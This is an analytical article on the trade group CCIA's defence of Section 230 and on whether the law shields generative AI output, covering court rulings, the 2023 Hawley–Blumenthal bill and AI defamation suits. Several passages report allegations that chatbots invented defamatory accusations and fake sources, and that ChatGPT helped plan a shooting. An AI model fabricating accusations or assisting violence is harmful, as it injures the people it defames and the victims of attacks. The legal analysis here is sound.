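# The Computer & Communications Industry Association on Section 230 and liability for generative AI

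## What Section 230 does and how CCIA defends it

Section 230 (47 U.S.C. § 230) is a US federal law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Social networks, search engines, review sites and anyone who runs a blog with a comment section rely on it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology and communications firms, has long defended it. In 2023 CCIA opposed a Senate bill that would have removed this protection where generative AI is involved. Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. CCIA now argues in the states against new liability for the companies that develop them.

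CCIA was founded in 1972 and has its main office in Washington, with others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It lobbies legislators, files briefs through a litigation center and publishes economic studies through a research center. CCIA says its members employ more than 1.6 million people. Several members develop AI, including Google, Amazon and Apple, which hold board seats alongside the satellite company EchoStar, according to CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives*. CCIA also runs a policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project (DisCo), where it argues for its positions at greater length than in press releases.

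### The statute, applied to one forum post

Suppose a user of a local forum falsely writes that a named baker puts spoiled meat in the pies, and the baker loses customers. Under ordinary defamation law, the baker could sue both the user and the forum that published the post, much as one might sue a newspaper for printing a libelous letter. Section 230 blocks the suit against the forum but still allows the suit against the user.

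The block comes from subsection (c)(1), a single 26-word sentence. It bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" (the forum) as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider" (the user). The baker's claim fails because it depends on treating the forum as the publisher of the user's words. Under a reading courts have followed since *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, the claim fails even if the baker asked the forum to delete the post.

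Section 230 protects a service only when the information comes from "another" information content provider. Subsection (f)(3) defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If the forum's own editor wrote the accusation, the forum is the content provider and has no protection. One post can also have two providers, the user who typed it and a service that helped develop it. The same definition governs the dispute over whether an AI system's output is someone else's information.

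The definition sets no limit on how much a service can help create content before it loses protection, so the courts set one. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a flat-sharing site that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then filtered listings by the answers. Housing groups said this broke discrimination law. The court held that a service loses protection when it contributes materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. The compulsory questions met that test, but a blank box for users' own comments did not. On the forum, a moderator could correct the spelling of the baker's name without contributing to the libel. But a moderator who cut the word "not" from "the baker does not use spoiled meat" would create the libel, and the court gave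 an example very close to this one.

Subsection (c)(2) prevents a post's author from recovering damages when the forum removes the post in good faith because it finds it obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Keller (2026), in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, testimony to a Senate committee, says Congress wanted this protection because of two court rulings from before 1996. Under those rulings, a service that moderated took on an editor's responsibility for whatever it missed, so a forum that deleted ten libels but overlooked the baker's would have been worse off than one that tolerated everything, which would have been safe. Keller, who was a lawyer for Google for ten years before studying platform law at Stanford, calls this the moderator's dilemma.

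Congress also wrote exceptions into subsection (e). According to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law, or federal civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. It preempts, or displaces, state laws that are inconsistent with it and leaves consistent ones in force. If the user had posted a pirated cookbook, copyright law would determine whether the forum was liable.

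### CCIA's two anniversary arguments

CCIA was defending Section 230 well before the debate included AI. In 2020, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the EARN IT Act, a bill on child abuse material that would have narrowed Section 230's protection. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, objected that exposing companies to liability for their efforts to find and report illegal material would defeat the bill's purpose. In 2026, Section 230's thirtieth year, DisCo published two broader defenses of the law.

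The Disruptive Competition Project's *Liability or Liberty?* argues that without Section 230, services would moderate out of fear, and it cites the European Union's Digital Services Act as a warning. It says that platforms under that law must discuss moderation continuously with officials, and that they give the officials what they seem to want because the fines are large and nobody can say exactly what satisfies the rules. It argues that repeal in the United States would put every online business in the same position, and that services would "over-moderate to placate regulators".

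This evidence is thin. The post cites no deleted message, fine or figure, and its only authority is Sarah B. Rogers, an under secretary of state in the current administration. The comparison is also flawed. Europe kept its liability shield when it adopted the Digital Services Act, which still protects hosts that do not know of illegal content or that remove it promptly once they do, and adds regulatory duties. Repealing Section 230 would not create a comparable regulator, and would expose services mainly to private plaintiffs in courts that apply the First Amendment.

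Keller makes a better case for the same fear. Where the law lets people demand removal and holds the platform liable if it wrongly refuses, the safest course is to grant every demand, since the platform rarely knows whether an accusation is true. Keller also explains that an agency with civil enforcement powers could use liability to threaten a service that carries speech it dislikes. The testimony cites Google's report that, of the demands to delist 7.8 million webpages under Europe's Right to Be Forgotten, nearly half were legally invalid. This is evidence that many invalid demands arrive, but not that Google granted them, and a company able to identify invalid demands is in a better position than most. Keller also describes a second safe course, which is to stop moderating and let scams and pornography accumulate. The DisCo post leaves this out, so CCIA's prediction of a blander internet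 covers only half of the moderator's dilemma.

The other post, the Disruptive Competition Project's *30 Exceptions for Section 230's 30th Anniversary* from February 2026, responds to people who call the law a blanket immunity. It lists 30 occasions on which Section 230 did not apply, described as drawn "from case law and in the statute itself".

The list does not quite match its title. Its 30 entries come from 27 cases, because *Roommates.com* fills three of them and *Doe v. Twitter* two. Every entry is a case, so the list omits the exceptions that Congress wrote, which would have been the easiest proof. One entry, *Gonzalez v. Google*, rests on a Ninth Circuit judgment that the Supreme Court vacated in 2023. Some entries are exceptions only in a generous sense, because the claims never concerned third-party content. *Diep v. Apple* is listed for a claim about Apple's own marketing statements,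 and *Anthony v. Yahoo* for an allegation that Yahoo had created the content itself. Subsection (c)(1) never covered either claim. *Barnes v. Yahoo* is a closer case. Someone else wrote the posts, but the surviving claim was that Yahoo had promised to remove them and then left them up.

Courts have let some claims proceed despite Section 230, such as those over product design (*Lemmon v. Snap*) or a website's part in completing transactions (*HomeAway v. Santa Monica*), so a senator who says platforms have absolute immunity is wrong. But a list of exceptions doesn't show how often Section 230 protects platforms. Keller cites a study of cases in which platforms raised Section 230. Courts relied on it as the primary ground in 42 percent of those cases, and in 28 percent they found the plaintiffs' claims invalid without needing it.

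The post offers the 30 entries as reassurance that the statute is "carefully calibrated", but it also complains that courts are "degrading" the law, borrowing the law professor Eric Goldman's word "swiss-cheesing". These positions are somewhat at odds, because CCIA is reassuring legislators with rulings it wants judges to stop making.

### Repeal bills and a lost appeal

Senator Lindsey Graham introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), S. 3546, with nine other senators on December 17, 2025. The bill would repeal Section 230 entirely two years after enactment. Its ten sponsors are five Republicans and five Democrats, and they include Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the 2023 bill on generative AI.

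The sponsors want different things from the bill. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), Senator Dick Durbin speaks of exploited children, which implies that platforms should remove more content. Marsha Blackburn speaks of censored conservatives, which implies that they should remove less. Blumenthal treats the threat of repeal as a way to make companies negotiate reforms now. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which held a hearing on Section 230 on March 18, 2026. Keller testified there that repeal could not make platforms liable for speech that the Constitution protects, which includes most hate speech and disinformation but not defamation or fraud. The bill lapses if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

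Meanwhile, the courts have changed how valuable Section 230's protection is to defendants. A defendant usually raises Section 230 in a motion to dismiss, before the parties have to hand over documents and sit for depositions, so winning at that stage keeps legal costs low. The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 10, 2026 addressed what happens after a defendant loses. Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and state attorneys general, had sued Meta, alleging among other things that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior and fail to check users' ages. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed. Meta appealed immediately.

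Federal appeals courts normally hear appeals only after final judgment. The collateral order doctrine makes an exception for a few rulings that a later appeal could not correct, such as one denying a legal right not to face trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gives such a right, citing the words "no cause of action may be brought" in subsection (e)(3). The panel disagreed, holding that those words are part of a preemption clause and that Congress may have added them to cover suits for injunctions, or simply for good measure. When Congress wants to spare defendants a trial, it says so plainly, as in a public health statute that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". The panel concluded that Section 230 gives a defense to liability, which an appeal after judgment can adequately protect. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have decided the question, reached the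 same conclusion in 2016.

Supporters of the law criticized the ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the result absurd and contrary to the statute's text. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, relays an objection from Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the law. Kosseff says the panel had the drafting history backwards, because the negotiators added the disputed words to preempt litigation. By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief in the case, defends the usual rule, arguing that an appeal at every stage would let parties prolong a case indefinitely and increase its cost.

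Masnick's headline overstates the ruling. Judges can still dismiss a claim on the first motion, and the trial judge in this litigation did so for part of the case. A defendant can also ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, though Meta had tried that and failed. The ruling denies defendants the right to appeal early without permission, and the panel pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had never held that they had that right.

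Still, a second opinion before trial can save a company a lot of money. Keller gives the example of Veoh and YouTube, two video sites that faced very similar suits over copyright, which Section 230 doesn't cover. Both won on nearly identical grounds, but YouTube spent over $100 million on legal fees, and Veoh went bankrupt before it won. Roommates.com also won late. The Ninth Circuit held that the housing law did not apply to choosing a roommate, but only four years after the company had lost its Section 230 protection.

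The example is awkward for CCIA because YouTube belongs to Google, and Keller concludes that today's incumbents would survive without the law while their smaller competitors probably would not. Google, Amazon and Apple can afford to lose a motion to dismiss. Their concern is the number of suits, since each one that survives the motion brings document requests and pressure to settle, and Masnick counts more than 3,000 suits in the social media litigation alone. The argument that legal costs can ruin a company is a good one, but it applies mostly to companies much smaller than those on CCIA's board.

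### The letter in the Google case

A week after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, CCIA asked a California court for the kind of early review that Meta had failed to get. CCIA's *Application for Permission to File Amicus Curiae Letter and Amicus Curiae Letter* (2026), dated August 17, supports Google in *Haynie v. Google*. An amicus letter comes from someone who is not a party to the case, but CCIA states in a footnote that Google is one of its members and that Google took no part in drafting the letter.

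According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also backs Google, the plaintiffs seek to represent older Californians and allege that Google violated the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act by letting advertisers target insurance and banking ads by age. Google filed a demurrer, the California counterpart of a motion to dismiss, and the Superior Court of Santa Clara County overruled it on June 11, 2026. Google then petitioned the state's Sixth District Court of Appeal for a writ of mandate, an order that lets a higher court correct a trial judge before the case ends.

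CCIA argues that the advertisers are the content providers and that Google supplied neutral tools. Google offered the same advertising platform to everyone, and the plaintiffs do not allege that it "specifically encouraged" any advertiser to discriminate, so CCIA concludes that Google did not materially contribute to the illegality under *Roommates.com*. The letter relies most on *Calise v. Meta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred non-contract claims over scam advertisements even though Meta had allegedly invited them. CCIA argues that holding Google liable would force it to vet how every advertiser uses the platform, and that under *Calise*, Section 230 rules out a duty to monitor third parties' content.

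*Calise* helps Google, but the case is somewhat different. A scam ad is unlawful because of what the advertiser wrote, whereas the insurance ads in *Haynie* are lawful and the alleged wrong is that some people are kept from seeing them. The advertiser picks the age range, but Google built the control that excludes people outside it. It is debatable whether that control is more like the blank comment box in *Roommates.com* or the site's compulsory questions, and calling it "neutral" does not settle the matter.

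Earlier courts have decided this question against the platforms. The trial judge relied mainly on *Vargas v. Facebook*, a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision on discriminatory ad targeting. CCIA replies, reasonably, that *Vargas* is unpublished and older than *Calise*. The letter does not cite *Liapes v. Facebook*, also from 2023. In that case, another district of the California Court of Appeal let an Unruh Act suit over age- and sex-targeted insurance ads proceed despite Section 230. *Liapes* does not bind the Sixth District, but it is a published state ruling on nearly the same facts. DisCo's list includes both *Vargas* (number 12) and *Liapes* (number 30).

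The letter is also less careful about the law's limits than the blog. It describes Section 230 as covering "all claims arising from user actions" apart from federal criminal proceedings and intellectual property claims, which leaves out the exceptions for communications privacy and sex trafficking. It gives no evidence for its forecast that "innovation in the Internet ecosystem would cease." To support the law's economic value, it cites a report crediting the digital economy with 18 percent of US output, but that figure shows the sector's size and does little to explain it. The report's publisher, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, signed a separate letter supporting Google the next day, according to NAI (2026), an advertising industry group that also signed it.

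Google may not need Section 230 to win. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that ordinary age-based advertising does not violate the Unruh Act. If that argument succeeded, the case would end without a ruling on whose content the ads were. The petition still appears to be pending as of early December 2026.

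## Whether Section 230 covers what an AI system writes

In the *Haynie* letter, CCIA defends Google by arguing that a search platform is "neither a content creator nor speaker" and only connects people with what others have written. That description is harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody else wrote the sentences it produces and the company offering it usually decided how to train it. To use Section 230, the AI company has to show that someone else supplied the harmful part of the output.

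*How Changes to Section 230 Could Affect AI Innovation*, a blog post from CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project, is CCIA's main attempt to answer this question. It dates from about March 2023, the month after Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The post is a tentative argument, not formal policy. It sets out points on both sides, and CCIA calls it "merely a stepping stone".

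### The argument for AI search

The post is mostly about search engines that answer in prose. CCIA argues for protecting them because their answers draw on websites that the search engine would otherwise have listed as links. Bing credits those sites in footnotes and does not claim the content as its own. CCIA also argues that the user asked for the information, a point it takes from *Gonzalez v. Google*, which the Supreme Court had heard in February 2023. Eric Schnapper, the plaintiffs' lawyer, argued there that whatever a service shows people without a query from them is the service's own new content. CCIA infers that an answer to a direct question could be protected.

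The post also gives an argument against protection. A page of links lets readers choose among sources, but a single written answer may look like the one the service considers best. Lisa Blatt, Google's lawyer, had told the justices to ask whether a website "endorsed" the content, and CCIA concedes that a single answer might count as an endorsement even if it credits its sources.

Neither lawyer's standard is the law. Under the material contribution test from *Roommates.com*, a footnote helps an AI company claim immunity only if the cited page contains the accusation. Schnapper's standard would also protect too much. If someone asks a chatbot about a neighbor and it invents a criminal record, the user requested an answer but did not supply the record.

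### Justice Gorsuch's poetry

In *Gonzalez*, the family of an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry" and that this "goes beyond picking and choosing". He was referring to subsection (f)(4), which lists what a covered service's software may do, including "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Lawyers for both sides agreed with him that anything beyond the list would be unprotected.

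CCIA replies in the post that a search summary is not very generative compared with the output of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which makes original artwork from a description. It therefore treats image generators as harder to defend than search summaries.

CCIA could make a better argument than its current one from the word "digest" in subsection (f)(4), since condensing several websites into a paragraph is digesting in the ordinary sense. But that subsection only helps establish that a company runs the kind of service the law covers. The information must still come from someone else, and whether the output is new is a poor test of that. If a user asks for a picture of a named baker sweeping rats into the dough, the image is new but the accusation is the user's. A two-line summary that confuses the baker with a convicted namesake is hardly creative, but no one other than the AI system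 made the accusation.

Gorsuch's remark has no legal force, and the Court never returned to it. In May 2023 the justices held in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that the plaintiffs had not shown that the platform aided terrorism. They decided *Gonzalez* on the same reasoning, without ruling on Section 230. Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Christopher Cox, who wrote the law together, point out that Google and Twitter "do not have Section 230 to thank" for the result (Wyden and Cox, 2023).

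### The copyright analogy

The weakest part of the post is an analogy to copyright law. The US Copyright Office had refused to protect AI-generated images because the person who requested them was not their creator. CCIA suggests that this rationale could help bring AI search answers within Section 230, since no human directly writes them either. In a footnote, it adds that treating AI differently in the two areas of law could cause confusion.

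Copyright depends on whether a human author made the work, while Section 230 depends on who is responsible for the information. Section 230's definition of a content provider covers any "person or entity", including a company, so the absence of a human author does not show that another party provided the output. The copyright analogy may even weaken CCIA's argument, because if the user who typed the prompt did not create the output, the company cannot name that user, the most obvious candidate, as "another" content provider. Section 230's exception for intellectual property also separates the two fields.

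Courts had dealt with services that make their own content long before chatbots. Robert Anthony, who used Yahoo's dating sites, alleged that Yahoo made up profiles and sent them to subscribers whose memberships were about to end. Yahoo invoked Section 230, but the trial judge rejected that defense in *Anthony v. Yahoo! Inc* (Whyte, 2006). He italicized the word "another" when quoting the statute and reasoned that if Yahoo had manufactured the profiles, it was the content provider.

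CCIA acknowledges this ruling in the Disruptive Competition Project's 2026 list of exceptions, conceding that Section 230 "on its face does not apply" to such an allegation. People who sue over chatbots make a similar allegation, but Anthony accused Yahoo of inventing profiles deliberately, whereas nobody at an AI company decides to write a particular falsehood. The definition of a content provider does not mention intent, though a company could argue that it is not "responsible" for a single sentence produced by a general statistical process.

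### One accusation, three versions

The baker from the forum example could also sue an AI company over a false statement that the pies contain spoiled meat. The company runs an interactive computer service, and a libel claim treats it as a publisher, so Section 230 protection depends on who supplied the accusation. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for Congress, predicts that courts will decide product by product and claim by claim whether the law applies. It cites scholars who place AI products on a spectrum from search engines that retrieve text, which are more likely to be covered, to "creative" engines.

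**A search summary repeats a false claim from a website.** This scenario suits CCIA best. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google search result made it look as if he was involved in a child indecency case. A federal appeals court held that Google's automated edits, such as removing spaces and changing the font, did not contribute materially to the alleged libel. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230*, a February 2026 paper, extends that reasoning to an AI tool that "simply aggregates existing information", even when the information is defamatory. If the summary attributes the accusation against the baker to a forum user and links to the post, the company should win.

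A Section 230 defense might fail if an AI summary changes the claim it summarizes. In a 2023 lawsuit, a man alleged that an AI summary on Bing mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact may have come from a website, but the false combination did not. The Congressional Research Service compares such output to *FTC v. Accusearch*, in which a site that paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records lost Section 230 protection because it had helped develop the unlawful content.

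A court in Munich considered a similar mix-up in 2026. Techdirt reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had confused two publishers with other companies and falsely tied them to scams, a connection found in none of the cited sources. The court treated the summary as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. German law has no Section 230, so the ruling doesn't show how the American statute applies. But it weakens CCIA's reliance on footnotes, because a summary can cite sources that don't support it.

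Even accurate copying can mislead. Anthony also alleged that Yahoo sent out genuine profiles of people who had left the dating service as if they were still available. Whyte let that claim proceed too, because the alleged fraud lay in how Yahoo presented the profiles. A summary that presented a ten-year-old hygiene report as current would raise the same problem.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a bakery is like, and it answers that inspectors found spoiled meat there, an accusation that appears on no website. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the best-known case for Section 230 protection in March 2023. In passages that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Miers argues that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input" because it produces nothing until someone prompts it and works from text that other people put online. Miers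 also relies on rulings in which two federal trial courts protected search engines whose autocomplete suggested embarrassing terms next to plaintiffs' names. Like autocomplete, a language model predicts which words come next.

But the judges in those cases reasoned that the suggestions showed only that other users and websites had connected the name with the term. Nobody had connected the baker with spoiled meat, and asking what a bakery is like accuses no one. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers the point about training data with law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and that this does not excuse them from libel.

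A more technical argument is that the model is a neutral tool, because the same process produces both harmless and libelous answers. The Congressional Research Service takes this argument seriously, noting that a federal appeals court protected Facebook's matching algorithms partly because they treated all content alike. But Facebook was matching users with material that other users had written, whereas no third party wrote an accusation that the model made up.

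Most of the other readings agree on this version. Wyden and Cox write that generative AI applications "by definition, create content", and EFF says that an AI tool that fabricates harmful content is its creator. Brad Carson, who heads the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Senate Commerce Committee in March that the company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets its parameters, so the output is not the content of "another" (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). He wants Congress to write this into law in case courts read Section 230 too broadly, as he thinks they did after *Zeran*, while EFF wants to leave unclear cases to judges.

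The lawmakers' view is awkward for CCIA because its *Haynie* letter cites a brief by Wyden and Cox as evidence of what Congress intended for targeted advertising. Judges need not follow what legislators say years after a vote, and "by definition" is too sweeping to apply to a summary that copies its source faithfully. Still, CCIA would have difficulty justifying its reliance on the two men's views about advertising if it ignored their views about AI.

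A rival who knows the baker's pies are fine tells the chatbot to write a review accusing the baker of using spoiled meat, then posts it. Section 230 does not protect the rival, because the accusation is the rival's own. If the chatbot only turned the instruction into grammatical English, its developer has a good defense, much like the moderator who corrects a spelling. The forum that carries the review may also be protected, since Carson accepts that Section 230 may still cover hosting AI-written posts.

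But chatbots tend to add details. Suppose the review also says a customer spent three nights in the hospital, which the rival never mentioned. The baker would say that the developer's product made the lie more damaging. The developer would reply that the review was already libelous without that detail. In March 2026, a federal judge in California had to decide a similar dispute over advertisements.

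### What the courts have held

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram that promoted a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, a tool that expands an advertiser's idea into finished text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta." The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a companion case in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had amplified ads the scammers wrote.

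Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies from its index or its user, but not text it creates. On that reading, the baker could sue over the invented hospital stay, and CCIA's search summaries would be protected only where they stay close to their sources.

*Bouck* is a weak precedent. Seeborg is a trial judge, and at that stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The investors ultimately lost in June, when he ruled that if Meta had helped write the false ads, the suit was really about false statements that led people to buy securities, and federal law bars people from bringing such suits under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason.

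Two earlier rulings from the same federal district reached different results because the platforms used AI for different tasks. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), which is also on CCIA's list of exceptions, the court held that automated ad tools might contribute enough to a scam ad for the platform to lose Section 230 protection. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a platform kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still calls the use of Section 230 for features that rely on generative AI outputs "an issue of first impression".

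### What AI companies argue instead

There are so few rulings partly because companies sued over chatbots have often relied on other defenses. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of rape and had taken part in the January 6 riot. He says the tools also fabricated their sources, which makes his case similar to the baker's invented accusation. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood but dropped that case.

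In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google moved to dismiss, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damages. For purposes of the motion, Google assumed that an AI output can be defamatory. Judge Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments on July 24 and did not mention Section 230 in her opinion.

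Ordinary libel law can be enough to protect an AI company. Adams contrasts the case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence. That evidence showed that the person who received ChatGPT's false statement had seen disclaimers and that a reasonable reader would not have believed the statement. The plaintiff also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew it was probably false. The baker could defeat a Section 230 defense and still lose in the same way, although a private person usually has to prove less about the defendant's state of mind than a public figure like Starbuck does.

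Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, chose a First Amendment defense when Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the company's motion to dismiss, which argued first that the First Amendment bars liability for allegedly harmful speech, as courts had held for music, films and video games, and then that product liability law does not apply to a service. Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026.

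Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on the case against Character.AI, told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that the company had not claimed Section 230. He thought this suggested that AI companies recognize the defense is probably not valid for chatbots. Furlong is not neutral, and defendants leave out arguments for tactical reasons. For example, it is awkward to argue that a chatbot's words are protected expression and also that they are somebody else's information. But early dismissal is valuable, so a company with a good Section 230 defense would have had a strong reason to raise it.

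Some plaintiffs are arguing against a Section 230 defense in advance. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Her complaint argues that OpenAI is an information content provider. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has since asked the court to reject a First Amendment defense.

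## The 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal bill and CCIA's objections

On June 14, 2023, before any court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI output, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, tried to settle the question by statute. They introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, *S. 1993* (2023), which would add one exception to the list in subsection (e) of Section 230 and one definition to subsection (f).

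The sponsors' main example was deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people. They argued in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) that companies "complicit in this process" should be held accountable in court. Hawley said Congress must not repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with Section 230 and Big Tech. Blumenthal wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their business decisions while they were still developing products. The release describes the bill as applying to "AI companies", but the bill's text covers any "provider of an interactive computer service", including local forums.

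### The bill, clause by clause

The definition covers an AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. Because it depends on what a system can do, a general-purpose language model counts even when it is used only to label posts as spam. The bill doesn't define "novel" or set a minimum length, so a tool that suggests the next word may count too. Read literally, the "and" requires a system to produce every kind of media on the list, which would exclude a text predictor. But a court would probably treat the list as alternatives, because the literal reading would also exclude systems that only generate images, and the sponsors were plainly worried about those.

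The exception applies when the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision" of generative AI "by the interactive computer service". This covers services that run AI themselves ("use") and services that offer it to their users ("provision"). "Involves" is a much looser standard than the material contribution test, because the AI need not have contributed to what made the content unlawful. But the AI must be the service's own. If someone makes a deepfake with one company's image generator and posts it on another company's social network, the bill removes any Section 230 defense from the first company but not from the second, unless the network's own AI was also involved.

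The exception covers civil claims and criminal charges under federal or state law. Section 230 already does not limit federal criminal law, so the bill adds only civil claims and state prosecutions. The bill preserves the protection in subsection (c)(2)(A) for services that remove objectionable posts in good faith, but not the separate protection in (c)(2)(B) for those who supply filtering tools to others.

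The bill would remove a defense without creating any new liability, so a plaintiff would still have to prove libel or some other wrong. If Wyden and Cox are right that chatbots create their own content, a chatbot's developer has no Section 230 protection to lose. The bill would then matter most to services that host users' posts and provide some AI assistance, and CCIA's objections are mainly about those services.

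### Three days in December

Six months later, Hawley planned to "hotline" the bill, a procedure in which Senate leaders' staff ask every senator's office whether anyone objects to passing a bill without debate. If nobody objects, the Senate can pass it by unanimous consent.

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, organized a letter against the bill, according to the law firm Akin in *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), dated December 11, went to the Senate's two party leaders. The signatories ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group.

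Some versions of the letter don't list CCIA. TechFreedom listed 13 organizations in its press release the next day, without CCIA, and the R Street Institute's copy has only ten. The copy on CCIA's website has the same argument and lists 14 organizations, including CCIA. The most likely explanation is that groups kept joining and CCIA was among the last.

The coalition took no position on whether Section 230 protects AI output. It noted that the law's own supporters disagree, citing Jess Miers on one side and Wyden and Cox on the other, and argued that Congress should not cut the debate short with overbroad language. (Miers has since changed sides. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, published in January 2026, she calls AI providers "at least partial 'creators'" of what their chatbots write, which puts them outside the law's protection.)

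The coalition also warned about state law, citing a Texas bill from March 2023. That bill would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion drugs, and would have exposed online services that carried such information to civil suits. Section 230 would have blocked enforcement against those services. The coalition argued that under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced the bill against any service that offered AI tools or used them to moderate content. The text of S. 1993 supports this concern, but the coalition did not mention the First Amendment, which would still have given the services a defense.

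CCIA issued its own statement from its president, Matt Schruers, on December 12. On December 13, Hawley asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the bill, a request that a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was the only senator to object on the floor, according to Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023).

Cruz agreed that Section 230 was "too broad" but wanted to reform it rather than remove it, and he complained that no committee had considered the bill (Washington Examiner, *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*, 2023).

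Some coverage described this as a vote. Cohen (2023), in *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote*, wrote that the Senate "shot down" the bill, though the same article explains how unanimous consent works. The Lobby's *S. 1993*, a page on a bill-tracking site, shows no roll-call votes, and the only action listed in LegiScan's *US SB1993* is the referral to the Commerce Committee in June 2023. The episode therefore does not show how many senators opposed the bill.

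### Schruers's objections, tested against the text

Schruers complained, accurately, of "a rushed hotline process without adequate debate". Hawley and Blumenthal had held a hearing on AI oversight in May 2023, but a month before they introduced the bill and in a different committee from the one that received it. The objection doesn't bear on the bill's merits, and a committee hearing would have answered it.

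He next argued that the bill "could make even predictive text subject to litigation". Suppose a user of the forum types "the baker puts spoiled meat in the", the forum's comment box suggests "pies", and the user accepts it and posts the sentence. Today the baker can sue the user but not the forum, because guessing the last word contributed nothing to the lie.

Under S. 1993, the user's position would be the same, but the forum's would change. The suggestion tool is probably generative AI if it runs on a language model. The forum provided the tool, and the tool supplied part of the post, so the conduct behind the claim arguably "involves" the tool. The forum would then lose its subsection (c)(1) defense because the tool suggested one harmless word. Subsection (c)(2)(A) wouldn't help, because it protects a service from liability for taking posts down, and the forum left this one up.

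The baker would still have to prove fault, which libel generally requires. Fault is hard to prove against a forum that never saw the post, but easier if the forum ignored a complaint. Either way, the forum would have to argue the issue in court, possibly after handing over documents, whereas under current law Section 230 would end the case on the first motion.

Schruers is right about this example, but the coalition went further, arguing that a platform could face liability for all its users' posts "simply because it provided predictive text". The bill's wording doesn't clearly support that. If the user had ignored the suggestion and typed "pies" by hand, it would be hard to call the tool part of the conduct behind the baker's claim. If the suggestion had come from the keyboard on the user's phone, the forum would have neither used nor provided any AI.

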